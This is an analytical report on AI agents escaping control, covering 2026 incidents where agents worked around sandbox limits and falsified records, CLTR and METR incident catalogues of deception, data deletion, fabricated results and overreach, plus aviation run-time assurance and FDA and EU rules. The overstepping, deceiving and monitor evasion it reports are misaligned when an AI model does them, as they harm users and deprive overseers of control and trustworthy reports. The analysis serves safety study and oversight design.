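The legal scholar Deven Desai argues that the companies failed to specify limits and build safeguards. Most of the table supports his view, especially Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. It now tells testers to write such limits as orders, such as not to use the internet, so that the orders still apply if the model turns out to have access.

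The Hugging Face attack shows that specifying a limit is not enough. Under ExploitGym's instructions, the agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used anything else. They discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get round it. Their training had rewarded similar behaviour, so clearer instructions might have changed little. Desai's point about safeguards is better supported here, because a limit on the network does not depend on whether an agent respects it.

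Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, holds that control is already being lost. His claim is hard to dispute as a description of what happened in July. For nearly two weeks OpenAI did not know its agents were on the internet, so it could not direct or correct them. Anthropic did not notice its first incident for about three months. Both companies had a working off switch but, like Wiener's operator, did not know they needed to use it.

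The table does not support Russell's claim if it means that people can no longer keep such agents within limits. Some ordinary controls also worked. The public registry's own security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and Hugging Face shut the agents out by cancelling their access. Anthropic reviewed recent tests it had run in its own sandbox system and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find that models had exploited mistakes in how staff had set up some sandboxes.

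However, the table cannot rule out Russell's concern about more capable systems. No agent in these incidents faced a full set of the best known safeguards, so the incidents reveal little about how well such a set would hold. The agents of July 2026 found new flaws within days of a repair, and more capable ones may find them faster. Desai's remedy would then still be the right one to try first, but it would have to improve as quickly as the agents did.

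Outside researchers may soon have better evidence on this. Shortly after California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to study its models and safeguards from inside the company, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which would let outsiders examine the training stage that the August investigation left out.

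## What incident counts and opinion surveys can show

The 2026 investigations explained a few break-ins in detail but could not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Two organisations collect such cases more widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, searches social media for users' complaints, and METR gathers cases from company documents and its own tests.

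### Searching X for complaints

CLTR runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how it works. The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They then narrowed the results in three steps.

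| Step | How it worked | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Keywords, plus an image or chat link | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A cheap language model discarded unrelated posts but kept doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 rated the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts needed at least 5 | 895 posts |
| Removing duplicates | Software and manual checks grouped posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

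The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it counts "scheming-related" incidents, which need to involve only covert behaviour or misaligned goals. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, which means that scheming looks more likely than an ordinary mistake, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. No incident scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

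Most of the harm was slight or easy to repair, and the most harmful cases often showed the least clear signs of scheming. For instance, Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's whole drive after he asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that a model's misunderstanding of its instructions may explain such losses better than a hidden goal.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined ratings slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This is a good result on a small sample, but the model selected 895 posts from 183,420. If it wrongly accepted one in every 500 unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts could not reveal an error rate that low.

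Removing duplicates also matters, since 112 of the 895 posts were about a single agent that deleted a user's emails. The researchers checked the larger groups by hand and split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. By their own description, however, one of these was a round-up of several companies' failures and two were later reports of events already on the list, so the split adds only about three too many to the total. One of the Replit events, the deletion of a company's database, also appears to be the one that made news in July 2025, before the study period began. The count can therefore reflect when people post about an event rather than when it happens.

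### The rise to March and the peak in July

The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. More talk about AI does not fully explain this, because over the same period posts that passed pre-screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI alongside a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold. Statistical tests also make it very unlikely that the rise was due to chance, but they cannot identify its cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that it may reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in how models tend to behave, and changes in what people report. Companies released at least eight new agentic models or tools during those five months.

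The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) was typical of the coverage. However, the record was only about 8% above the earlier peak. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes CLTR's figure of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with 10.5 a day in March.

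These figures imply that the count roughly halved between March and June before doubling again. People probably did not halve their use of agents in the spring, so the drop probably had another cause, such as improved models or fewer people posting about failures. The apparent trend also depends on the dates chosen, with very rapid growth from October to March and very little from March to August.

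CLTR also reports that a growing share of incidents are more severe, involving more deception or a larger departure from what the user wanted. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of which caused no significant harm. One agent, for example, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

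### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller, with 44 cases in mid-2026. METR includes a case only if the agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The cases come from three sources.

- METR found 18 while testing the abilities of models that companies had shared with it. It had identified more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that looked most interesting after a quick review.
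- Another 24 come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies supplied the other two anonymously.

METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to hide this. Each scale has four tiers based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within their task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier.

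These scales address control more directly than CLTR's score, which measures how strong the evidence is. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

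This conclusion is encouraging, but it partly follows from the method, because the catalogue would not include an agent that had erased the evidence. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The catalogue also predates the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents falsified some of their own records.

The catalogue can't be used to rank companies either. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's documents, but this may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures. METR collected the cases for a wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of these companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and each could remove or anonymise details. METR also admits that it held back some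 unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

In the assessment, METR found that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have made the deployment very hard to shut down, but expected them to become more able to do so in the following months.

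### The missing denominator

Like the public record of retrained products, both counts leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. Suppose people give agents 1 million tasks in one month and post 100 complaints. In the same month a year later, they give agents 10 million tasks and post 500 complaints. The number of complaints would have risen fivefold, but the rate would have halved, from 100 per million tasks to 50.

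The rate of complaints may also differ from the rate of misbehaviour. Suppose users reported one incident in ten in the first month, so that the 100 complaints represented 1,000 incidents, or 1,000 per million tasks. The number of incidents behind the 500 later complaints depends on how willing people still are to report them.

| Share of incidents reported in the later month | Actual incidents | Incidents per million tasks | Change in the rate |
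|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 500 | Halved |
| 1 in 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 1 in 40 | 20,000 | 2,000 | Doubled |

The same applies to the 4.9-fold rise on X. If the use of agents grew more than 4.9-fold between October and March and people's reporting habits stayed the same, agents became less likely to misbehave on a given task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that estimating models' propensities would require data on interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which their method cannot provide. AI companies hold much of this information. Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs is a rare example of an incident count that comes with the total number of runs.

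The choice of denominator also matters. An agent that works for eight hours has far more chances to go wrong than a chatbot answering one question, so the rate per task could rise while the rate per hour fell. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated count of news reports, incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. A surge in articles about AI companies' share prices would lower that proportion regardless of how safe the systems were.

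A raw total is still useful for some purposes. In the example, people have to deal with at least five times as many incidents as before, even if each task has become safer. A sudden jump can also alert a developer or government to a faulty update. The Observatory is better suited to this kind of warning than to measuring how dangerous agents are.

### Who reports, and what they report

*Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes CLTR's caution that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how readily they report problems. Eastern Eye adds that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Developers quickly notice a deleted file and are used to discussing faults in public, whereas a nurse or a bank clerk may not recognise an agent's misbehaviour, or may have signed a confidentiality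 agreement. A famous case can also prompt people to post similar ones they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and they are probably right. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, contained only a small fraction of the cases they found. Their count is especially likely to miss successful deception, because a user who believes an agent's false report has no reason to complain.

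Other errors inflate the count. Anyone can fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour. The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and posts with missing context, but they did not routinely contact the people who posted. A shared chat link is stronger evidence because the user cannot edit the conversation. But few such links exist for agents that work outside a chat window, and those agents can do the most damage.

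Many posts also include a confession. In one, an AI system invented results for a trading test it had never run, then told the user it had done so "to sound authoritative". The invented results are good evidence of misbehaviour, but the confession is much weaker evidence because a language model can produce a plausible motive for almost anything a user accuses it of. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning that models write while they work does not always reflect what led to their answers.

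Automated counts can also treat news about incident totals as new incidents. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* records coverage of the Observatory's July total as a separate incident. An AI-generated explanation lists injury to people through cyberattacks among the harms, although the Observatory had said that most of its cases caused no significant harm.

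### Whether learning was the cause

Few of the published cases show that a system misbehaved because it had learned something after release. Neither CLTR nor METR scores cases for this, and a screenshot of one session cannot show whether the same system would have behaved differently a month earlier. Most of the examples that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe involve agents that deleted data, exceeded their permissions or falsely claimed to have done work, all of which a model could do on its first day of use.

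One example does involve stored memory. Google's Gemini mentioned a tool the user had previously used. It then planned to hide that this came from saved information and claimed to have inferred it. The memory supplied the fact, but nothing in the case suggests that the model learned from it to conceal its source.

Developers can investigate causes more thoroughly than users can, but even they are often unsure. Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI said it was uncertain of the cause but suspected a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injections (commands hidden in the text an agent reads), which would mean the model learned the behaviour before release.

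Comparing the agent with an unadapted copy, as in the laboratory experiments, could show whether later learning caused an incident. A user who has lost files is unlikely to make this comparison, but the company that runs the agent could. The company could also publish the model's version and memory settings with each serious incident, which would let outsiders distinguish faults caused by adaptation from those present from the start.

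### Two stories that changed in the retelling

Two of the best-known stories about learning machines escaping control did not happen as people usually tell them. In summer 2017, many news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a language people could not understand.

The story began with *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper published that June by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues. Two programs had to divide a set of books, hats and balls, and the items had different values for each program. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring each program by the value of the items it obtained. When both programs kept learning from each other, their messages drifted from normal English and became repetitive, because the score did not reward them for staying intelligible.

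The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they kept one of the two programs fixed and let only the other learn. They also mixed in further training on the human conversations. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The programs did adapt in a way nobody wanted, as people fear, but the story contradicts the fear that such programs can't be controlled, because the researchers noticed the drift and corrected it with a simple change to the training.

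No machine had actually learned the behavior that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, described at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The society's summary, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported his account of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

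News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied it had run one, and on 2 June the society added a correction from Hamilton, who said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. He still considered the outcome plausible.

As a thought experiment, the story describes reward hacking reasonably well, but it depends on a poor design. Killing the operator helps the drone only if it is allowed to fire without approval. If every strike required an approval signal from the operator, the drone could earn no more points after killing them. A drone that could forge the signal could still get around this rule, so the designers would also have to protect the signal.

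### What surveys measure

Stories like these may affect how many people fear losing control of AI. Surveys can measure how common this fear is, but not whether it is justified, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. A person could want this because her bank replaced its staff with a chatbot, without worrying that the chatbot would escape the bank's control.

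Another survey asked about much more powerful systems. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. This shows broad support for caution, but people can want proof that AI is controllable without expecting to lose control of it.

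*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey to ask researchers directly about control. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals responded, about 15% of those invited. The survey asked some participants how likely it was that people's inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median answer was 10%. It asked others how likely future AI advances were to cause the same outcome for any reason, and their median answer was only 5%.

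These medians cannot both be sound estimates, because losing control is only one way AI might cause such a disaster. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The two groups may also have differed by chance, but the result suggests that many researchers did not have a settled figure in mind. The survey predates the agents of 2026, so opinions may have changed since.

The same researchers were more confident that AI would surprise people. More than 80% thought it likely that by 2043 some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Many of them evidently saw surprising behaviour and a permanent loss of control as separate matters.

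In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the reasons behind such disagreements. The experts fell broadly into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off. Learning about these arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

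## How aviation, medicine and product law keep adapting systems within limits

Some industries have decades of experience with machines that adapt. Engineers were testing aircraft with self-adjusting controllers by the late 1950s. Medical regulators and lawmakers have since had to decide how to handle products that change after approval.

### A controller that sets its own gain

A flight controller compares the motion the pilot asked for with the motion its sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain determines how strongly it reacts. If an aircraft is rolling 4 degrees per second too slowly, a gain of 0.5 moves the surface by 2 degrees and a gain of 2 moves it by 8. In thin air the surfaces have little effect, so the controller needs a high gain. In dense air the same gain makes the controller overcorrect, and the aircraft starts to oscillate.

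The X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, encountered both conditions within minutes. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet before gliding home. One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The controller's designers therefore did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately.

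The controller adapted far less than a language model does, since it adjusted only one gain for each of three axes. It worked well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft, and NASA judged it better for flights out of the atmosphere. When engineers once coated one side of the tail with experimental material, making it about an inch thicker than the other side, the aircraft handled no differently.

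The controller's main weakness was that it measured stability only by the size of oscillations within a certain range of frequencies. A large command from the pilot could saturate the electronics and hide those oscillations. The controller then kept raising the gain when it should have lowered it, and the control surfaces began to swing as fast as their motors could move them. Like proxy rewards in reinforcement learning, the measurement became unreliable in extreme conditions.

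### The X-15 accident of November 1967

Major Michael Adams took off in this aircraft on 15 November 1967. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight from its recorded data. One minute after launch, the motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin.

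Adams recovered from the spin after three turns but was then in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. Barshi and colleagues concluded that the electrical fault started the accident, but that the adaptive controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft.

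Several known controls could have prevented this. Nobody had tested the motor for high altitude, because managers did not require such tests for equipment they considered unimportant to the flight. Ground staff saw clear signs of malfunction almost three minutes before the spin, yet they kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. According to NASA (2015), they assumed that he understood the situation better than they did. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission. Disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the final oscillations, but the evidence indicates that Adams forgot to do this when he switched to manual control.

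The accident was therefore a failure to implement controls, even though adaptation contributed directly to it. But it would be unfair to blame Adams much for not using the switch. He had an extremely high workload, an instrument that displayed different information in different modes, and only seconds to act after the spin. Designers could have made the adaptive system disengage automatically when the pilot changed to manual control.

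Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, called the accident the only fatal flight accident up to that time of a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of flights such vehicles made.

### Proving that an adaptive controller is stable

Early designers mostly adjusted their controllers by rules that seemed sensible. One, the MIT rule of 1958, changed a setting in whichever direction reduced the current error. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, explain that the rule could make an aircraft unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. Researchers turned instead to a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

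A Lyapunov function is like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. The energy is never negative, and friction keeps reducing it, so the ball can never climb higher than its starting energy allows. An engineer who finds such a function for a controller can work out a limit on the controller's behaviour without calculating its whole path.

Suppose x is an error that the controller should reduce to zero. Left alone, x grows at a rate of a × x, and nobody knows the value of a. The controller pushes back with gain k, and raises k for as long as it measures an error:

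rate of change of x = (a − k) × x

rate of change of k = x²

The quantity V = x² + (k − a − 1)² changes at the rate 2(a − k)x² + 2(k − a − 1)x², which simplifies to −2x², so V never rises, whatever the value of a. If a = 2 and the system starts with x = 1 and k = 0, V starts at 1 + 9 = 10, so the error can never exceed √10, or about 3.16. The error actually rises to 2.24 and then falls to zero, while the gain settles at 4.24.

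The controller succeeds here without learning the value of a, since any final gain above 2 would have worked. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this as typical of the field, which put stability before accurate learning. Learning the true values also requires inputs that vary enough to reveal them. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), even with this priority, full proofs for two major families of adaptive controller came only at the end of the 1970s, and they assumed ideal conditions.

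### When the aircraft differs from the model

Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how much those conditions mattered. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) and a longer report the next year, they examined a wide class of adaptive controllers on systems with fast motions that the designer's model left out, such as the bending of a wing. Certain inputs, or small disturbances in the measurements, could make the controller's gain rise without limit until it set off those motions and the system became unstable.

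The example above has the same fault. Suppose the real controls respond a tenth of a second late, a delay the model ignores. The system is then stable only if the gain stays between 2 and about 14.5. Suppose also that sensor noise keeps the measured error at about 0.1 even when the aircraft is steady. The gain then rises by 0.1² = 0.01 every second, so it climbs from 4.24 to 14.5 in about 17 minutes. The flight seems normal until then. Afterwards, the growing oscillations make the gain rise faster.

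The proof is mathematically correct, but it describes a model without delay or noise, and the real aircraft has both. When a journal published the paper by Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, its editor noted that it had already stirred discussion among specialists for several years. The MIT group's 1988 report, *Adaptive Control*, called the impact of the group's research significant and controversial.

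Engineers responded by changing how controllers adapt. For instance, a controller can stop adjusting its gain whenever the measured error is below 0.2, so that noise of 0.1 no longer changes it. The guarantee is then weaker, because the error is certain to become small but may never reach zero. A designer who knows roughly how unstable the aircraft can be may also cap the gain at a fixed value. Both changes limit learning, and Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation, a common way to keep machine learning models from fitting their data too closely.

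In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested whether these methods might have helped Adams. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control much as the real one had, while a modern design recovered and completed the manoeuvre. The modern controller estimates how much of the error comes from surfaces that have reached their limits and adapts only to the rest, which addresses a weakness of the MH-96.

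They concluded that all of the programme's flights would have been safe with modern controllers. This goes beyond their evidence, because they chose the type and size of the fault themselves, and their simulated aircraft could not recover from the spin, although Adams did. A better controller also could not have stopped him from misreading an instrument.

Adaptive controllers have remained difficult to certify. Orr and VanZwieten write in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that many adaptive designs are infeasible for high-risk vehicles because engineers cannot analyse their stability in the way certification requires. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA chose a simple design in which an adaptive part adjusts the response of a conventional fixed-gain controller. The adaptive part increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and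 reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion over more than 100 trajectories.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a learning controller without verifying it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that they instead add and verify a monitor, a simple backup controller and a switch between the two controllers. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a formula for one version, in which the monitor predicts where the learning controller's next command would take the system. If the predicted state is safe, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

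For example, suppose an aircraft under a learning controller is descending at 100 metres per second. The backup is a pull-up that takes one second to begin and then slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 100 metres of altitude during the delay and 100² ÷ (2 × 20) = 250 metres afterwards, or 350 metres in all. The designers require a clearance of 50 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks.

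| Height now | Height at the next check | Lowest point if the backup starts then | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 m | 410 m | 60 m | Allows the command |
| 410 m | 400 m | 50 m | Allows the command |
| 400 m | 390 m | 40 m | Starts the backup now, for a lowest point of 50 m |

The learning controller can fly the aircraft without restriction above 400 metres, and nothing it learns can take the aircraft below 50 metres. The 50-metre limit holds only if the monitor has the right height and the right model of the pull-up. A damaged aircraft that can slow its descent by only 15 metres per second every second needs 433 metres to recover, so it hits the ground. Run-time assurance therefore shares the weakness Rohrs found in stability proofs, but engineers have a much smaller model to check.

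The best-known example in service is Auto GCAS, which rolls a fighter aircraft upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Those rescues are not evidence about learning controllers, because the system took over from human pilots who had passed out or lost their bearings. The switching principle is the same, though, because the monitor works regardless of why the aircraft is heading for the ground.

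Flight tests also show why a learning controller needs a fallback. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes tests in which engineers deliberately made a remotely piloted aircraft less stable in roll. The learning system made large errors at first, then quickly learned the new behaviour and flew as expected. The human pilot could also fly the altered aircraft, but with difficulty. He took off in the normal configuration, switched on the instability only at a set height, and restored the normal configuration before landing. The early errors therefore happened when the aircraft had room to recover and the pilot could easily make it stable again.

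### Medical devices approved with their future changes

A medical device usually has no equivalent of an aircraft's pull-up. A program that reads X-rays may miss a disease in thousands of patients before anyone notices, so regulators concentrate on reviewing updates before they reach clinics. Under older practice in the United States, a significant change to an approved device could require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which discouraged manufacturers from improving devices that could have learned from new data.

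The FDA now lets a maker get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray (2024) describe the plan as part of the device's initial marketing application. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has to cover the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

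The maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify where the images come from, who labels them, which test each new version must pass and how the maker will inform hospitals. If a version fails the test, the maker does not release it. The plan would not cover changing the program to look for pneumonia as well. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that makers do not need a new application for each change the plan covers, but that some modifications still require one.

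How much protection this gives depends on the test. If each version must find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in 200 known cases, a retrained version that finds only 88% on average has about a 22% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries ten such versions, each on 200 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. With 2,000 cases in each test, the chances fall to about 0.3% for one version and 3% for ten. A plan therefore needs a large enough test and a limit on repeated attempts, or frequent updates will gradually let worse versions through.

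A plan also protects only against faults that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. A regulator reviewing a plan can ask about such omissions before the product reaches anyone, which is probably the greatest advantage of the FDA's approach over a company's own release rules.

The FDA's guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities, according to the agency's standard statement, quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. The plan itself has more force because the FDA authorises it together with the device.

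It is hard to say how many approved devices adapt in use. In 2019 the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had cleared were typically "locked", meaning they stayed the same until their makers changed them. It has since authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, but its public list does not separate locked devices from adaptive ones. A change control plan does not mean that a device learns continuously either, since a maker can retrain it in batches and freeze each version. Medicine therefore offers good evidence on controlling planned updates, but much less on controlling systems that learn from every patient.

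### European law on products that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that it applies to frozen models as well as learning ones. Its strictest product rules are for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess credit or serve as safety parts in regulated products. If a high-risk system keeps learning after deployment, Article 15 requires its maker to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. The Act uses this term for biased outputs that influence the system's later inputs, as when a hiring program learns from the careers of people it previously selected.

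The Act deals with planned changes much as the FDA does. A maker must show that a high-risk system meets the rules before selling it, and must do so again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the maker described them in the technical documents for the original assessment. The main difference is that for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, makers assess their own systems, so no outside reviewer has to agree that the planned changes are safe.

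These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. There is therefore no record yet of how well they control learning systems.

The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when such a system does harm. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Under Article 7, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects the product. According to an explanatory passage in the directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop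 unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

For injured consumers, this closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because a maker can no longer escape liability just by showing that nobody could have predicted what its machine would learn. The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product, although member states may remove it. This defence resembles the distinction between a lack of control and a failure to implement controls, since both depend on what people could have known at the time. A maker that keeps updating a product still controls it under the directive, so it has reason to keep looking for defects after the sale.

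Both laws leave gaps. The directive provides for compensation to people for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not to companies for lost money. The AI Act's high-risk list does not include agents that buy office supplies. A company whose purchasing agent learned to split its orders would have to rely on its contract with the supplier and its own spending cap.

### What carries over to general-purpose agents

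Run-time assurance needs a limit that a device can measure and a safe state that the system can reach in time. General-purpose agents, which may handle payments, files and correspondence, meet these conditions for only some of their actions.

| What the agent does | Can a device measure the limit? | Is there a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Spends money | Yes, as a total across all accounts | Yes, refuse the payment |
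| Changes files | Mostly, by folder and type of change | Yes, if the system keeps earlier copies |
| Connects to other computers | Yes, with a list of permitted addresses | Usually, block the connection |
| Sends messages | Partly, by recipient and number but not by meaning | Only before the message leaves |
| Advises someone in distress | No agreed measure exists | No, because silence can also do harm |
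| Runs a hospital's bookings | Partly | Only while staff can take over |

Companies can use existing technology for the actions in the first three rows, and the main question is whether they do. Steps that are harmless individually may be harmful together, so the monitor has to track everything the agent has done so far. Research on self-driving cars has begun to address a similar problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier safety monitors checked mainly for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its method checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within its remaining budget.

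The part that enforces the limit also has to be simple enough to verify. OpenAI relied on a complicated package service to keep its agents off the internet, which was like giving an aircraft a backup controller that nobody has checked. A sandbox with no outside connection would have been closer to what aviation engineers mean by assurance.

A gust of wind may expose a weak point in an aircraft's monitor by chance, but an agent trained to reach a goal may try thousands of actions and learn to repeat the ones that get past its monitor. Engineers therefore cannot estimate the risk from agents only by measuring how often random failures occur. They need to prevent the agent from changing the monitor and test the monitor against agents that are trying to defeat it.

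Predicting the effects of an action is harder too. The aircraft's monitor can calculate a pull-up from speed and height, but a company has no such formula for predicting what will happen if an agent runs an unfamiliar program. The company can run the program on a copy of its system first. This works well for a database but poorly for an email to a customer, because a copy can't reproduce the customer's reaction.

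Change control plans would be easiest to adopt for agents with narrow jobs. A company could let a booking agent remember customers' preferred times but not alter its own permissions, then test it on the same 500 bookings after every batch of new memories. A general-purpose assistant has no such list of tasks, so passing a fixed test is weak evidence that it will handle the next unusual request well. Its developer can still specify which parts may change and keep earlier versions, but would have to approve many changes with much less evidence than the FDA expects for a device that reads X-rays.

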